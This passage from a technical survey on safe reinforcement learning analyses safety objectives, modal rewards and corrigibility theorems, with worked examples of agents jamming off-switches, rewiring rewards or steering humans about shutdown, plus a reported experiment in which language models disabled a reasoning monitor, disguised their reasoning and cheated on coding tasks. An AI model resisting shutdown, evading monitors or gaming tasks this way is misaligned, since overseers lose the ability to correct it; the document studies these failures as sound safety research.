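whether it does so at step 1 or step 10,000. A safe run costs nothing. The expected cost of a policy is therefore its probability of a violation divided by $1-\gamma$, and minimising one minimises the other. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the robot with the single 2% risk has an expected cost of 2 and the robot that is certain to fail has a cost of 100.

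Goodall and Belardinelli use this to prove that the policy with the lowest expected cost is maximally safe. For every risk level $\varepsilon$, if any policy can keep the risk from a given state below $\varepsilon$, this policy does too. The proof assumes a finite MDP, an automaton that correctly detects the bad prefixes, and violated states that the agent can never leave. The last assumption always holds, because later events cannot undo a bad prefix. They also assume that some policy has a non-zero chance of staying safe. If none does, the proposition still holds but is trivial, because every policy is equally unsafe.

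The cost is Markov in the product MDP, but the discount has to vary with the state. A discount of 1 also makes learning less reliable, because it removes the usual guarantee that errors shrink. Suppose a robot can wait safely in the corridor forever. The equation for the risk of waiting only requires that risk to equal the risk of waiting one step later. Any number satisfies it, so an estimate that starts too high may never come down. If the transition probabilities are known, starting every estimate at zero avoids the problem.

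A maximally safe policy ignores the task, so Goodall and Belardinelli train a second policy for the task and use the safe one as a backup. At step $t$, the task policy may act only if the backup policy could take over afterwards with a total risk below an allowance $\varepsilon_t$. They state that the overall risk stays within $\varepsilon$ if the allowances add up to at most $\varepsilon$ and the backup policy's risk at the start is below $\varepsilon$.

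That bound is too low, because the backup policy's risk can add to the allowances. Suppose the limit is 10%, with an allowance of 5% for the first step and 5% for all later steps combined. If every first action carries a 9% risk and the backup policy is safe after that, the backup policy must take the first action, and the task policy can then use the later 5%, for a total risk of about 13.5%. The correct bound is the backup policy's initial risk plus the sum of the allowances, which is less than $2\varepsilon$. A designer can restore the intended limit by subtracting that initial risk from $\varepsilon$ before dividing the rest into allowances.

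### A patient safety objective and an impatient task

A designer who adds a safety objective with a discount factor near 1 to a task objective with a lower one cannot consistently express the combination as a Markov reward, as Pitis (2023) proves in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*.

The theorem assumes that each objective and the combined preference satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and that today's ranking of tomorrow's choices agrees with tomorrow's ranking. It also assumes that both objectives affect the result, and that the combined preference meets the indifference condition in Harsanyi's theorem, so its value is a weighted sum of the separate values. The core of the proof is short:

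1. Take two plans that are equally good for safety but not for the task. The difference in combined value between them comes from the task alone.
2. Put the same step in front of both plans. The task difference shrinks by the task's discount, so the combined difference must shrink by that factor too. The combined discount therefore equals the task's discount.
3. Now take two plans that are equally good for the task but not for safety. By the same reasoning, the combined discount equals the safety discount.

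Both can be true only if the two discounts are equal, and in that case a weighted sum of Markov rewards works.

A robot with a faulty brake shows what goes wrong. It can have the brake repaired at any time, at the cost of one day's work, worth 1 point. Each day with the faulty brake brings a 0.1% chance of an accident with a penalty of 50 points, or 0.05 points on average. The task discount is 0.9 per day and the safety discount is 0.99. Seen from the first day, the total costs are:

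| Repair the brake | Lost work | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Today | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| After 1 day | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| After 8 days | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.82 |
| After 20 days | 0.12 | 0.91 | 1.03 |
| Never | 0 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The best plan is to wait eight days. But the robot's state is the same every morning until it repairs the brake, so if it adds up the two objectives afresh after eight days, it prefers to wait another eight. It therefore never repairs the brake, which is the worst option in the table. Pitis's own example is a procrastinator who every day plays and plans to work from tomorrow on. A Markov reward can't fix this, because if postponing the repair is strictly better on one morning, it is strictly better on every morning.

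Pitis solves this by adding each objective's current weight to the state. Each step multiplies that weight by the objective's own discount and divides it by the combined discount. If the combined discount is 0.99, the weight of the task falls by about 9% a day. Postponing the repair on the first day saves 0.1 points of work but adds 0.05 points of harm. By the eighth day of waiting, the saving has shrunk to 0.047, which is less than the harm, so the robot repairs the brake as planned.

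The reweighting is equivalent to an accident penalty that grows by 10% a day relative to the task. After 100 days, the task has less than a ten-thousandth of its original weight. The agent becomes increasingly cautious, but only because it follows its first day's preferences on every later day. Pitis considers that undesirable if preferences may change, and suggests mixing in some of the original weights at each step, which makes the agent slightly less consistent.

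Ranking safety strictly first avoids the conflict. The theorem requires continuity, which a strict priority violates. A two-part reward keeps the objectives separate, so they can have different discounts. In the example, a robot that ranks safety first repairs its brake today.

### The smallest sufficient memory

The hospital robot needs one fact about its past, and the robot with the faulty brake needs a weight that changes daily. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, derives the necessary memory from the preferences themselves instead of leaving the designer to guess it. Two histories can share a memory state if they meet three conditions:

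- They end in the same state of the environment.
- Every plan for the future is equally good after either history.
- They still meet these conditions after any further step that is the same for both.

The third condition lets the agent update its memory from the latest step without looking back at the full history. Under the kitchen rule, the robot's next kitchen trip is unsafe whether it has visited the ward once or five times, so those histories share a memory state. If it hasn't visited the ward, the trip is still safe, so that history needs a different state. Computer scientists similarly find the smallest automaton for a rule by merging prefixes that exactly the same continuations would turn into violations.

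Haskell proves that, under axioms that include continuity and consistency over time, the preferences can be calculated step by step on this reduced state, and that no smaller memory would be enough. If the available actions also depend only on the reduced state, and some technical conditions hold, the agent can find an optimal policy using that state alone. The theory covers only problems with a fixed number of steps, and continuity excludes strict priority for safety. The memory may also be as large as the whole history.

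### What the agent could have done

A reward function cannot express a rule such as "always be able to return to the start", even if it is calculated from the agent's whole history. Suppose a robot walks through a door and stays in the room behind it. The door opens from both sides in one building but locks behind the robot in another. The history is the same in both, so the total reward is also the same, but the robot has kept the rule only in the first building.

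Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal, after the philosophical term for facts about what is possible or necessary. They define a modal reward as a function $R^{\Diamond}(s, a, \tau)$ of the state, the action and the environment's entire transition function $\tau$. For example, such a reward might give 1 point for reaching a goal and −1 for entering a state from which the agent cannot return to the start.

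Their theorem has two parts. The first is that in any one environment, some ordinary reward ranks all policies exactly as the modal reward does. This holds because, once $\tau$ is fixed, $R^{\Diamond}(s,a,\tau)$ depends only on the state and action. The second is that no single ordinary reward gives the same ranking as the modal reward in every environment unless the modal reward is "vacuous". This follows from the definition, since a modal reward is vacuous if some ordinary reward gives the same ranking in every environment. The theorem therefore does not establish which modal tasks are vacuous.

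An ordinary reward cannot express the rule about returning. Suppose a robot can enter a red room or a blue room and stay there. In one building only the red room has a way out, and in another only the blue room does. The modal reward ranks the red room higher in the first building and the blue room higher in the second. Each choice produces the same history in both buildings, so an ordinary reward must rank the two choices the same way in both.

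Skalse and Abate again object to tailoring a reward to one environment, because here the designer would have to list every state from which the robot can return. A computer can produce that list quickly from an accurate map, so obtaining the map is harder than making the list.

They also sketch a way to learn modal tasks without a map, though they haven't tested it. The agent learns how well it *could* do at certain side tasks, such as returning to the start, and its reward depends on those estimates. To keep a robot away from places where an accident could quickly happen, the side task gives 1 point for reaching an unsafe state, with a discount of 0.7, and the main reward subtracts the best achievable score. If an accident ends the run, the penalty is 1 point at one step from a cliff edge, 0.24 at five steps, and 0.04 at ten. The robot therefore keeps its distance even if its simulator slightly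 misplaces the edge.

Their formula for keeping the robot able to return to the start is less reliable. It multiplies the task reward by a number that is 0 when the robot can't return and close to 1 when it easily can. This works if task rewards are positive. But if the reward for each step is -1, a robot that traps itself gets 0 instead, so the formula encourages it to break the rule. Subtracting a penalty instead of multiplying would avoid this.

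### Checking the requirement as a constraint

A designer can also leave the requirement out of the reward and check it whenever the policy changes. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, do this for rules written in a logic of probabilities and branching futures, such as "with probability at least 0.9, return to the start without an accident". Their algorithm starts with a policy that satisfies the rule. In each state, it discards the actions that would make the probability too low and chooses the remaining action with the highest expected return. They state that the result always satisfies the rule, and that no permitted change in a single state would improve it.

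A much better policy may still exist, but reaching it could require changes in several states at once. Makarova and Abbas add random changes so that the search can continue when it gets stuck. In one small test environment, their method found the optimal policy in 42 of 100 runs with the best setting.

The check wrongly assumes that the agent will take the new action once and then return to its old policy. Suppose a robot at a work site can go home safely or keep working, which earns a point but carries a 5% risk of an accident. Its current policy is to go home. If it works once and then goes home, it gets home safely with probability 0.95, so the algorithm permits working and changes the policy to do so. But under the new policy the robot chooses to work every time, so it never goes home and eventually has an accident. The algorithm should recalculate the probability under the new policy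 before accepting that policy.

Even with that correction, the method checks whether the agent's own policy returns to the start, not whether the agent could return. A robot that stays in a room with an open door fails the first test and passes the second. To check whether the agent could return, the designer can calculate the highest probability of returning from each state under any policy. The rule then becomes "stay in states where this probability is high enough", an ordinary safety property that a penalty or a constraint can enforce. The calculation requires the transition probabilities, or a good estimate of them. If the robot's map shows a door that opens from both sides but the real door locks, the robot will satisfy the rule and still be unable to get back.

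## Theorems about agents that must accept shutdown

A courier robot that can always return to the depot is still unsafe if it ignores an order to return. Suppose its dispatcher can switch it off by radio. The robot loses task points when it is switched off, so if it maximises those points, it has an incentive to jam the radio. A penalty for accidents doesn't remove that incentive.

Researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets the people in charge correct it or shut it down. Soares, Fallenstein, Armstrong and Yudkowsky set out the usual criteria in 2015, and Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, paraphrases them:

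1. The agent shuts down when asked.
2. It doesn't stop people from pressing the shutdown button.
3. It doesn't press the button itself or cause others to press it.
4. Any agents it creates also accept shutdown.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its ordinary goal.

The second and third criteria are hard to satisfy together. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* cites a theorem by Thornley that an agent with a preference about whether the button is pressed will try to cause or prevent the press accordingly. An agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have such a preference.

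In the off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell introduced in 2017, an agent has a reason to defer to a human because it wants what the human wants but is unsure what that is. Suppose the courier thinks a delivery has a 60% chance of being worth 10 points to the dispatcher and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Going ahead averages 2 points. If the dispatcher knows the answer, letting them decide averages 6, because they stop the bad deliveries. If the dispatcher decides wrongly more than 40% of the time, however, going ahead is better, and a courier that is certain gains nothing by deferring. *The Veto Variable* (2026) adds that an agent with another source of the same information may prefer to disable the switch, learn, and then decide. Deference in this game therefore depends on the agent's beliefs. The theorems below concern whether a reward can secure deference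 directly.

### Three rooms and a switch

*Corrigibility Can Be VNM-Incoherent*, by Alex Turner (writing as TurnTrout), studies a very small environment. VNM stands for von Neumann and Morgenstern. A run lasts ten steps and ends in room A, B or C, and the agent receives a reward only for the room it ends in. At the first step it can disable correction and then go wherever it likes. Otherwise, people correct it, and it must go to the room they choose.

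The agent is weakly corrigible if some optimal policy accepts correction, and strictly corrigible if every optimal policy does. If people choose A, accepting correction earns $R(A)$, while disabling correction earns the largest of $R(A)$, $R(B)$ and $R(C)$.

- Strict corrigibility would require $R(A)$ to be greater than that maximum, which includes $R(A)$ itself. No reward achieves this.
- Weak corrigibility requires $R(A)$ to equal the maximum. If the agent must accept correction towards any of the three rooms, all three rewards must be equal. Every policy is then optimal, and the agent has no goal.

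A reward that also depends on whether people corrected the agent can do better. If every corrected ending earns more than every uncorrected one, the agent is strictly corrigible. But if the agent can trick people into correcting it when they would normally leave it alone, it earns more by doing so.

A comment on the post points out that the result relies on the reward depending only on the final state. Suppose the rooms are worth 1, 2 and 3 points and the agent loses 10 points at the step when it disables correction. Accepting correction then earns at least 1 point and disabling it at most −7, so the agent is strictly corrigible whichever room people choose. It also never gains by tricking people into a correction, since it can reach the best room without one. An ordinary Markov reward can include this penalty. TurnTrout calls such a rule a "hacky prohibition", which is fair, because the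 designer has to recognise every way of disabling correction. Still, the example shows that the theorem doesn't extend to Markov rewards in general.

TurnTrout finds more promise in attainable utility preservation, which penalises an agent for changing its ability to achieve various other goals, compared with doing nothing. If doing nothing leads to shutdown, then preventing shutdown changes those abilities a great deal and incurs a large penalty. The penalty depends on what the agent could do in its environment, so it is a modal reward in Skalse and Abate's sense. TurnTrout says the method falls far short of a robust solution.

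In a note added in 2023, TurnTrout describes the post as correct but "practically irrelevant to alignment", because training uses rewards to adjust a policy, and real trained policies aren't optimal for those rewards. This objection applies to every theorem about optimal policies, including the more ambitious ones below.

### Five utilities in order of priority

Nayebi tries to satisfy all five criteria with a fixed list of utilities. In the one-round version, an assistant makes a private observation and may send the human a message. It then waits for approval, turns itself off, or acts without permission, which disables the off switch. If it waits, the human either lets it act or switches it off. Each utility is a function of the round's history.

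| Utility | How it scores a history | Range | Example weight |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| $U_1$, deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting without permission or turning itself off | −1 or 1 | 0.4 |
| $U_2$, switch access | Minus the change in the probability that the switch works | −1 to 0 | 0.3 |
| $U_3$, truthfulness | +1 if every statement is true, otherwise −1 | −1 or 1 | 0.2 |
| $U_4$, low impact | Minus the average change in a set of side measures, compared with doing nothing | −1 to 0 | 0.1 |
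| $U_5$, task | The value of the outcome to the human | $-B$ to $B$ | 0.01 |

The assistant maximises the expected value of $U_A = \alpha_1U_1 + \dots + \alpha_5U_5$, with weights that decrease down the list and satisfy three conditions:

$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac12\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5, \tag{W1}$$

$$\alpha_3 > \tfrac12\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5, \tag{W2}$$

$$\alpha_4 > \frac{2B}{|c_{\min}|}\,\alpha_5. \tag{W3}$$

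Here $c_{\min}$ is the non-zero value of $U_4$ closest to zero, so it measures the smallest impact that the assistant can have.

The proof compares the highest score possible with a breach to the lowest score possible without one. Let $B = 1$ and $c_{\min} = -0.5$, with the weights in the table. An assistant that acts without permission scores at most $-0.4 + 0.2 + 0.01 = -0.19$, even if it is truthful, has no impact and does its task perfectly. One that waits scores at least $0.4 - 0.2 - 0.1 - 0.01 = 0.09$, even if it lies, has the largest possible impact and fails at its task, so waiting is always better. Among policies that always wait, the same comparison rules out lies, and then impact.

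| Breach | Best score with it | Worst score without it | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Acting without permission or turning itself off | −0.19 | 0.09 | $\Delta_1 = 0.28$ |
| Lying | 0.21 | 0.49 | $\Delta_2 = 0.28$ |
| Having the smallest possible impact | 0.56 | 0.59 | $\Delta_3 = 0.03$ |

This applies the gap argument for penalties several times. The weight on switch access appears in none of the conditions, because an assistant that waits has already left the switch alone.

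If impacts can be arbitrarily small, $c_{\min}$ is zero and no weights work. In the 2026 workshop version of the paper, Nayebi suggests rounding impact up to the next multiple of a fixed amount, which makes $c_{\min}$ positive again. The other suggestion, to ignore impact below a threshold and penalize only the excess, leaves $c_{\min}$ at zero because the excess can still be arbitrarily small.

The last step of the proof also assumes that some truthful message leads to no impact at all, which may be false. Suppose an approved delivery changes one of the side measures enough to make $U_4 = -0.5$, while being switched off changes none. Approval then lowers the courier's score by 0.05 through $U_4$ and raises it by at most 0.02 through the task. The courier therefore prefers whichever truthful message is most likely to make the dispatcher refuse. That would steer people towards shutdown, which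 would violate the third criterion.

Even a perfectly corrigible assistant can do harm. In Nayebi's example, acting has a utility of −2, shutting down has a utility of −1, and a careless human approves everything. The assistant tells the truth and asks permission, and still causes the worse outcome. Expected utility can't be negative if the human always refuses actions that are worse than shutdown and shutdown isn't harmful on average.

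### What the impossibility result depends on

Nayebi motivates the separate utilities with a proposition that no single reward function can satisfy all five criteria across environments with three features:

- An action OFF ends the run, with reward 0 forever after.
- An action REWIRE replaces all later rewards with a constant $\bar r$ that is more than twice the largest ordinary reward.
- Some states are catastrophic for people but have positive reward.

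The proof has a part for each feature. If continuing has positive value, the agent doesn't choose OFF. Rewiring yields a return of $\bar r/(1-\gamma)$, more than any run without it, so the agent rewires. If the only way to reach a state with reward $\bar r/2$ is through a catastrophic state, the agent goes through it.

But the weighted sum $U_A$ is also a single number. In the workshop version, Nayebi acknowledges that the sum is linear but says that the gaps between the weights let it avoid the proposition. The gaps can't be the reason, because Nayebi's appendix extends the proposition to environments that depend on history, and the sum is a scalar reward on histories whatever the weights are.

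The proposition does not apply to the sum because Nayebi uses the sum in a different problem, a one-round game with no REWIRE action. If we add that action to a repeated version of the game with the example weights, ordinary play earns at most 0.61 per round, so rewiring earns more than 1.22 per round forever. The assistant that maximises $U_A$ then rewires as well.

Conversely, a single reward could deter rewiring if it still applied at the step when the agent rewires. Suppose ordinary rewards are at most 1, $\bar r = 3$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. If the new rewards start one step later, their discounted sum is 27, and an immediate penalty of 30 outweighs them. The penalty doesn't raise $\bar r$, which depends only on the largest reward. The proof excludes this case by having the agent receive $\bar r$ from the step when it rewires.

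The other two features are also assumptions about what the agent is rewarded for. The proposition doesn't cover reward functions that give catastrophes negative rewards. Nobody in the environment asks the agent to shut down, so it isn't disobeying anyone when it declines to choose OFF. Under the third criterion, an agent should not switch itself off.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* gives a simpler example of one number doing this job. Let $a^*$ be the human's order (1 for "shut down", 0 for "stay on"), $a$ what the agent does, and $x$ its choice on the task. The utility adds a bonus $M$ for following the order:

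$$\nu(a, x \mid a^*) = \nu_{\text{task}}(x) + M\cdot\mathbf 1[a = a^*].$$

If $M$ exceeds the range of task values, the agent obeys both orders to shut down and orders to stay on. The paper proves that, if the agent's preferences about shutdown are independent of its preferences about the task, the shutdown term must depend on which order is given. A fixed preference for being on or off always fails for one of the two orders.

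The paper nevertheless recommends a lexicographic utility, because the bonus must grow with the number of tasks, so no finite bonus is enough if that number is unlimited. Under either version, the agent may still try to influence which order the human gives. If shutdown prevents it from finishing the task, an agent that always obeys still does better when the human says "stay on", so it has a reason to persuade the human to say that.

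Nayebi calls $U_A$ lexicographic, but its weights guarantee only that the right policies score highest. They don't rank every policy by safety first, which no weighted sum can do outside degenerate cases. Ignoring the task, an assistant that always waits but always lies scores 0.2, while one that acts without permission once in a thousand rounds and is otherwise perfect scores about 0.6. Strict priority for deference would reverse that order.

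### How much error the guarantee allows

A real designer would have to learn these utilities from data, and the assistant might not find the exact optimum. Nayebi's second theorem allows for both. Let $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ be the largest error in the learned $U_A$ on any history, and $\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}$ the most that a better policy could add to the true expected $U_A$. Then

$$\Pr(\text{breach}) \le \left(\frac1{\Delta_1} + \frac1{\Delta_2} + \frac1{\Delta_3}\right)\bigl(\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}} + 4\varepsilon_{\text{model}}\bigr).$$

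This holds because a breach with probability $P$ reduces expected utility by at least $P\Delta$, and a nearly optimal policy's expected utility can't be far below the optimum. With the example weights, the first bracket is $3.6 + 3.6 + 33.3 = 40.5$, so a total error of 0.001 limits the probability of a breach to about 4%. The smallest gap accounts for 82% of that bound.

The designer can widen the smallest gap by reducing the weight on the task, but a planning error of the same size can then waste a larger share of the task's range. At a weight of 0.01, the best and worst task outcomes differ by 0.02 in $U_A$, so a planning error of 0.001 can waste 5% of that range. At a weight of 0.001, the range shrinks to 0.002, and the same error can waste half of it.

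The bound is looser than it needs to be. Since $\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}$ measures the shortfall in true utility, $P\Delta$ can't exceed it, and the model-error term is unnecessary. If the shortfall is instead measured in learned utility, which is all the assistant can observe, a model-error term of $2\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ is enough.

The assumption about model error is a bigger problem. Nayebi's abstract describes learning each utility to a given mean-squared error, but the theorem needs a limit on the error for every history. A model can be accurate on average and still be badly wrong about a few rare histories, and an agent that maximises the model's output has an incentive to seek those out.

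### Many rounds

The third theorem covers $T$ rounds with discount factor $\gamma$. The assistant can now create other agents, and a meter that ranges from 0 to 1 tracks how much control people have lost. The fourth criterion holds by construction, because the action that creates an agent copies the five utilities into it.

A breach may now pay off later, so each gap must exceed the most that the future could repay:

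$$\Delta_j > \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,B_{\max}, \qquad B_{\max} = \alpha_1 + \alpha_2 + \alpha_3 + \alpha_4 + B\alpha_5.$$

With the example weights, $B_{\max} = 1.01$ and the smallest gap is 0.03, so $\gamma$ must be below 0.015. The assistant would have to choose its actions almost entirely for the current round's reward.

Other weights don't help much. When $c_{\min} = -1$, they can satisfy the condition only if $\gamma$ is below 1/9. Since $\alpha_4$ must be smaller than the three weights above it, $B_{\max}$ is more than $4\alpha_4$, while $\Delta_3$ is less than $\alpha_4$, so the condition requires $8\gamma/(1-\gamma) < 1$. Nayebi overlooks this required order in stating that suitable weights exist for discounts up to 1/3. Clipping the rewards, which Nayebi proposes for discounts of 1/2 or more, doesn't help either. If clipping keeps every reward between $-m$ and $m$, no gap can exceed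 $2m$, and later rewards can offset up to $2m\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is at least $2m$ at these discounts.

If the condition holds and there are no errors, the assistant never commits a breach. With errors, the bound on the probability of a breach grows by a factor of about $1/\gamma$ with each round, because a late breach reduces discounted utility only slightly. At $\gamma = 0.01$ and a total error of 0.001, the example weights give a bound of 11% for one round and more than 100% for two.

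The restriction on the discount isn't only a weakness of the proof. Suppose the dispatcher is about to switch off the courier for good. By Nayebi's definitions, an agent that makes no move scores 0 for deference, and silence counts as truthful. Ignoring the small task term, the courier has two options:

| | This round | Each later round |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wait, and be switched off | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Break the switch, then always wait | −0.6 | 0.6 |

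Breaking the switch lowers the courier's reward by 1.2 now and raises it by 0.4 in every later round, for a total discounted gain of $0.4\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ from those later rounds. If the discount factor $\gamma$ is above about 0.75, the courier gets more reward by breaking the switch, because it can then keep collecting its reward for deference.

Setting the reward for waiting to 0 and for the alternatives to −2 removes most of this incentive. The one-round gaps stay the same, but the courier no longer loses any reward for deference by being off. Only the task term, worth at most 0.02 per round, still gives it a reason to stay on, so breaking the switch can't increase its discounted return unless $\gamma$ is above about 0.983. Adding a constant to a reward makes no difference within a single round, but it matters when the agent can affect how long it keeps receiving rewards.

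The theorem's other two guarantees are weak. If no breach occurs, the probability that the control meter ever exceeds $\lambda$ is at most $e^{-\lambda^2/(2T)}$. For ten rounds and $\lambda = 0.9$, this bound is 96%. The guarantee of net benefit requires the assistant's worst expected task utility to be at least $B$. Since $B$ is also the maximum, the assistant must do its task perfectly in every round, and even then the permitted error is zero.

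Nayebi also asks whether people could check an agent after an attacker has changed its utilities. No program can do this for every agent over an unlimited future. An agent could run an arbitrary computer program and misbehave only if that program finishes, so a perfect checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. For a limited number of steps, Nayebi proposes running the agent in repeated simulations and passing it if the estimated rate of violations is below 1/4. An agent that misbehaves in 10% of runs would usually pass this test, so passing can't certify a violation probability of zero, although the proposition claims it does.

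### Rewriting the goal

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) converts almost any existing goal into a new reward that removes the agent's reason to resist correction, rather than outweighing that reason.

In the paper's main example, a robot must cross a tile that sometimes triggers a shutdown request. A button elsewhere disables the tile. Suppose reaching the target is worth 10 points, pressing the button first loses 1 point, and the tile triggers a request half the time. The robot scores highest by going straight to the target and refusing any request.

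Simple incentives fail here. With a penalty of 20 for refusing a request, the robot averages 5 points if it goes straight to the goal and accepts requests, and 0 if it goes straight there and refuses them. It earns 9 by pressing the button first, so it does that instead. With a bonus of 20 for accepting shutdown, the robot gains by walking back and forth over the tile until a request arrives.

Hudson's method has three steps:

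1. Give the agent the option to refuse any request at no cost. It then has no reason to spend effort on preventing requests.
2. Reward each action with the return that the original goal would expect from it *if the agent refused*, whether or not it does.
3. Add a small bonus $\delta$ for accepting.

In symbols, the new reward for action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$R_C(s, a) = Q(s, a_{\text{refuse}}) + \delta\cdot\mathbf 1[\text{accept}],$$

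where $Q$ is the expected return under the original goal. The agent receives this reward when it chooses the action and ignores all later rewards, which $Q$ already takes into account.

| Plan | Original goal | New reward |
|---|---:|---:|
| Go straight there, refuse requests | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight there, accept requests | 5 | $10 + \delta$ |
| Press the button first, refuse requests | 9 | 9 |
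| Press the button first, accept requests | 9 | $9 + \delta$ |

The robot now goes straight to the target and accepts shutdown. Any positive $\delta$ works, because accepting and refusing would otherwise tie. Nayebi's weights, by contrast, must outweigh everything the agent could gain from a breach.

Hudson proves that the new goal is corrigible and that, until the first request, the agent performs as well as under the original goal with free refusal. Both results require that the original goal assign no intrinsic value to its own survival, and the performance result also requires that the environment respond to the agent's actions and not to its goal. Hudson also proves that, if the agent's goal survives every request, no other corrigible goal performs better by the original goal's standard. The new reward is a single number, but the designer must calculate it from the environment's transition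 probabilities or train a model to predict it. Like attainable utility preservation, it depends on what would happen if the agent acted differently.

The method doesn't rank safety above the task. If pressing the button lost the robot no points, both routes would score $10 + \delta$, and the robot might press it. If the route past the button were better by 0.1 points and the robot pressed it on the way, that route would score higher under the new reward. A safety-first agent would take the longer route to keep shutdown possible. Hudson notes that preventing a request must always lose the agent some reward, and that an agent may block shutdown as a side effect of something else.

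When the agent can create other agents, Hudson again uses strict priority to stop it from creating ones that resist correction. Hudson subtracts a penalty larger than the range of $Q$ for actions that create such agents, which is the same gap argument as before. The designer also needs a list of those actions.

Hudson tested the method by training small neural networks in a grid world like the one above, where the tile requested shutdown 90% of the time. Agents trained with the new reward accepted shutdown in 89% of runs, close to the maximum possible. Agents trained with ordinary rewards, or with a bonus for accepting shutdown, accepted it in fewer than 10% of runs.

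A second experiment gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating. A monitor read their reasoning and shut them down if it found an intention to cheat. When Hudson told the models that they could disable the monitor, they did so in 73% of runs. When the prompt instead described the transformed goal, the rate fell to 1%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%. The models still cheated in 92% of runs, because the transformation makes an agent accept correction but does not fix the faults in its original goal. These results are evidence that the models can follow a description of the goal, but they don't show that training on the reward would produce the same behaviour.

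## Experiments with agents trained on ordered safety and task rewards

Most of the proofs so far concern an agent that has already found the best policy for its reward. A real agent has to estimate risks from experience, makes mistakes while it learns, and stops training at some point. Experiments can measure how much these differences matter, but they can't rule out every reward function that might produce a given ranking, because they test only a few of infinitely many.

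### Choosing among the safest actions

In 2022, Skalse and colleagues published two kinds of learning algorithm for ordered rewards. In the first, the agent estimates two values for each action in each state, one for safety and one for the task. It then chooses an action in three steps:

1. Find the highest safety value of any action.
2. Discard every action whose safety value is more than a tolerance $\tau$ below that.
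3. Take the remaining action with the highest task value.

From time to time, the agent acts at random instead, so that it keeps learning about the other actions.

The courier's safety values are 0 for the detour and for staying put, and −0.1 for the shortcut. With a tolerance of 0.05, the courier discards the shortcut and takes the detour. With a tolerance of 0.2, it keeps all three actions and takes the shortcut.

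Without some tolerance, noise in the risk estimates would decide between equally safe actions, whatever they earned.

The agent updates its estimates with a variant of Q-learning, a standard algorithm that revises an action's value after each step. If action $a$ in state $s$ earns a task reward $r$ and leads to state $s'$, the new task value is

$$Q_{\text{task}}(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{task}}(s,a) + \alpha\Bigl(r + \gamma \max_{a' \in \Delta(s')} Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')\Bigr),$$

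where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\Delta(s')$ is the set of actions that pass the safety filter in $s'$. Ordinary Q-learning takes the maximum over all actions. Here that would make a state look valuable because of points that the agent could earn only by an action it will later discard.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this algorithm converges to the top policy in the safety-first ranking under five conditions:

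- There are finitely many states and actions.
- The rewards are bounded.
- Every discount is below 1, or every policy eventually ends the run.
- The learning rates shrink at a suitable speed, and the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- The tolerance is positive but smaller than the smallest difference in value between any two actions in the same state.

As stated, the last condition cannot be met when two actions are equally safe, because the smallest difference is then zero and no positive tolerance is below it. Those are the only cases in which the task reward can affect the choice. The proof still works if the condition counts only non-zero differences, the same repair that the Minmax penalty needed. Any tolerance below 0.1 then works for the courier.

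A designer rarely knows the smallest non-zero difference. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any tolerance $\tau$ and discount $\gamma$, the agent's eventual loss of safety is at most $\tau/(1-\gamma)$. With a discount of 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.001, that is 0.1, or ten percentage points of discounted accident risk if an accident has a safety reward of −1. The same limit applies to the loss of task reward, compared with the best safety-first policy. There is no such limit for a third reward, because a slightly looser filter may allow an action that scores very badly on it.

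The fourth condition means the agent has to keep trying dangerous actions. The theorem therefore guarantees a safe policy at the end of training but does not limit the number of accidents before then.

### A penalty that grows during training

The second algorithm adjusts the policy directly, in the direction that raises expected return fastest. It first improves safety until progress stops and records the level reached, $k$. It then improves the task return while keeping safety above $k - \tau$, by maximising

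$$J_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,(J_{\text{safe}} - k + \tau).$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ rises whenever safety is below the permitted level and otherwise decreases towards zero. In practice, the agent learns about safety and the task at the same time, but at a faster rate for safety, $\beta_1$, than for the task, $\beta_2$.

With two rewards, each update follows a weighted sum of the safety and task returns, with weights of $\beta_1 + \lambda\beta_2$ and $\beta_2$. Relative to the task, the weight on safety is therefore

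$$\frac{\beta_1}{\beta_2} + \lambda.$$

The method requires $\beta_2$ to shrink faster than $\beta_1$, so this weight, which in effect acts as a penalty during training, eventually exceeds any fixed threshold. This agrees with the theory, in which the right policy ranks highest under some finite weight, and the designer doesn't need to calculate that weight.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this algorithm finds a local optimum if the single-reward algorithm it builds on does, and a global optimum if that algorithm finds one, up to an error that depends on what the neural networks can represent.

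The proof for global optima has a gap because it assumes that a weighted sum of functions without false peaks has none either. This isn't true in general. For example, the sum of two separate hills can have two peaks, one lower than the other. The conclusion still holds if all the rewards have the same discount and the single-reward guarantee holds for every bounded reward. A weighted sum of the returns is then the expected return of another bounded reward, so the guarantee applies to it.

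### Three test environments from 2022

Skalse and colleagues compared three versions of their algorithms with three methods for constrained problems, running each one ten times in each environment. LDQN is the safety filter with a neural network instead of a table, and LA2C and LPPO are two versions of the growing penalty. Among the constrained methods, RCPO adjusts a penalty until the average cost is within a limit, AproPO searches for a policy whose cost and reward both lie in given ranges, and VaR_AC limits the probability of a high cost.

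- In CartSafe, the agent balances a pole on a cart and incurs a cost if the cart leaves a safe region. RCPO and AproPO had to keep the cost at or below 10. All the methods except VaR_AC became fairly safe. Of these, LDQN earned the most reward, about as much as agents trained without any safety objective. LA2C and LPPO reduced the cost further and earned the least.
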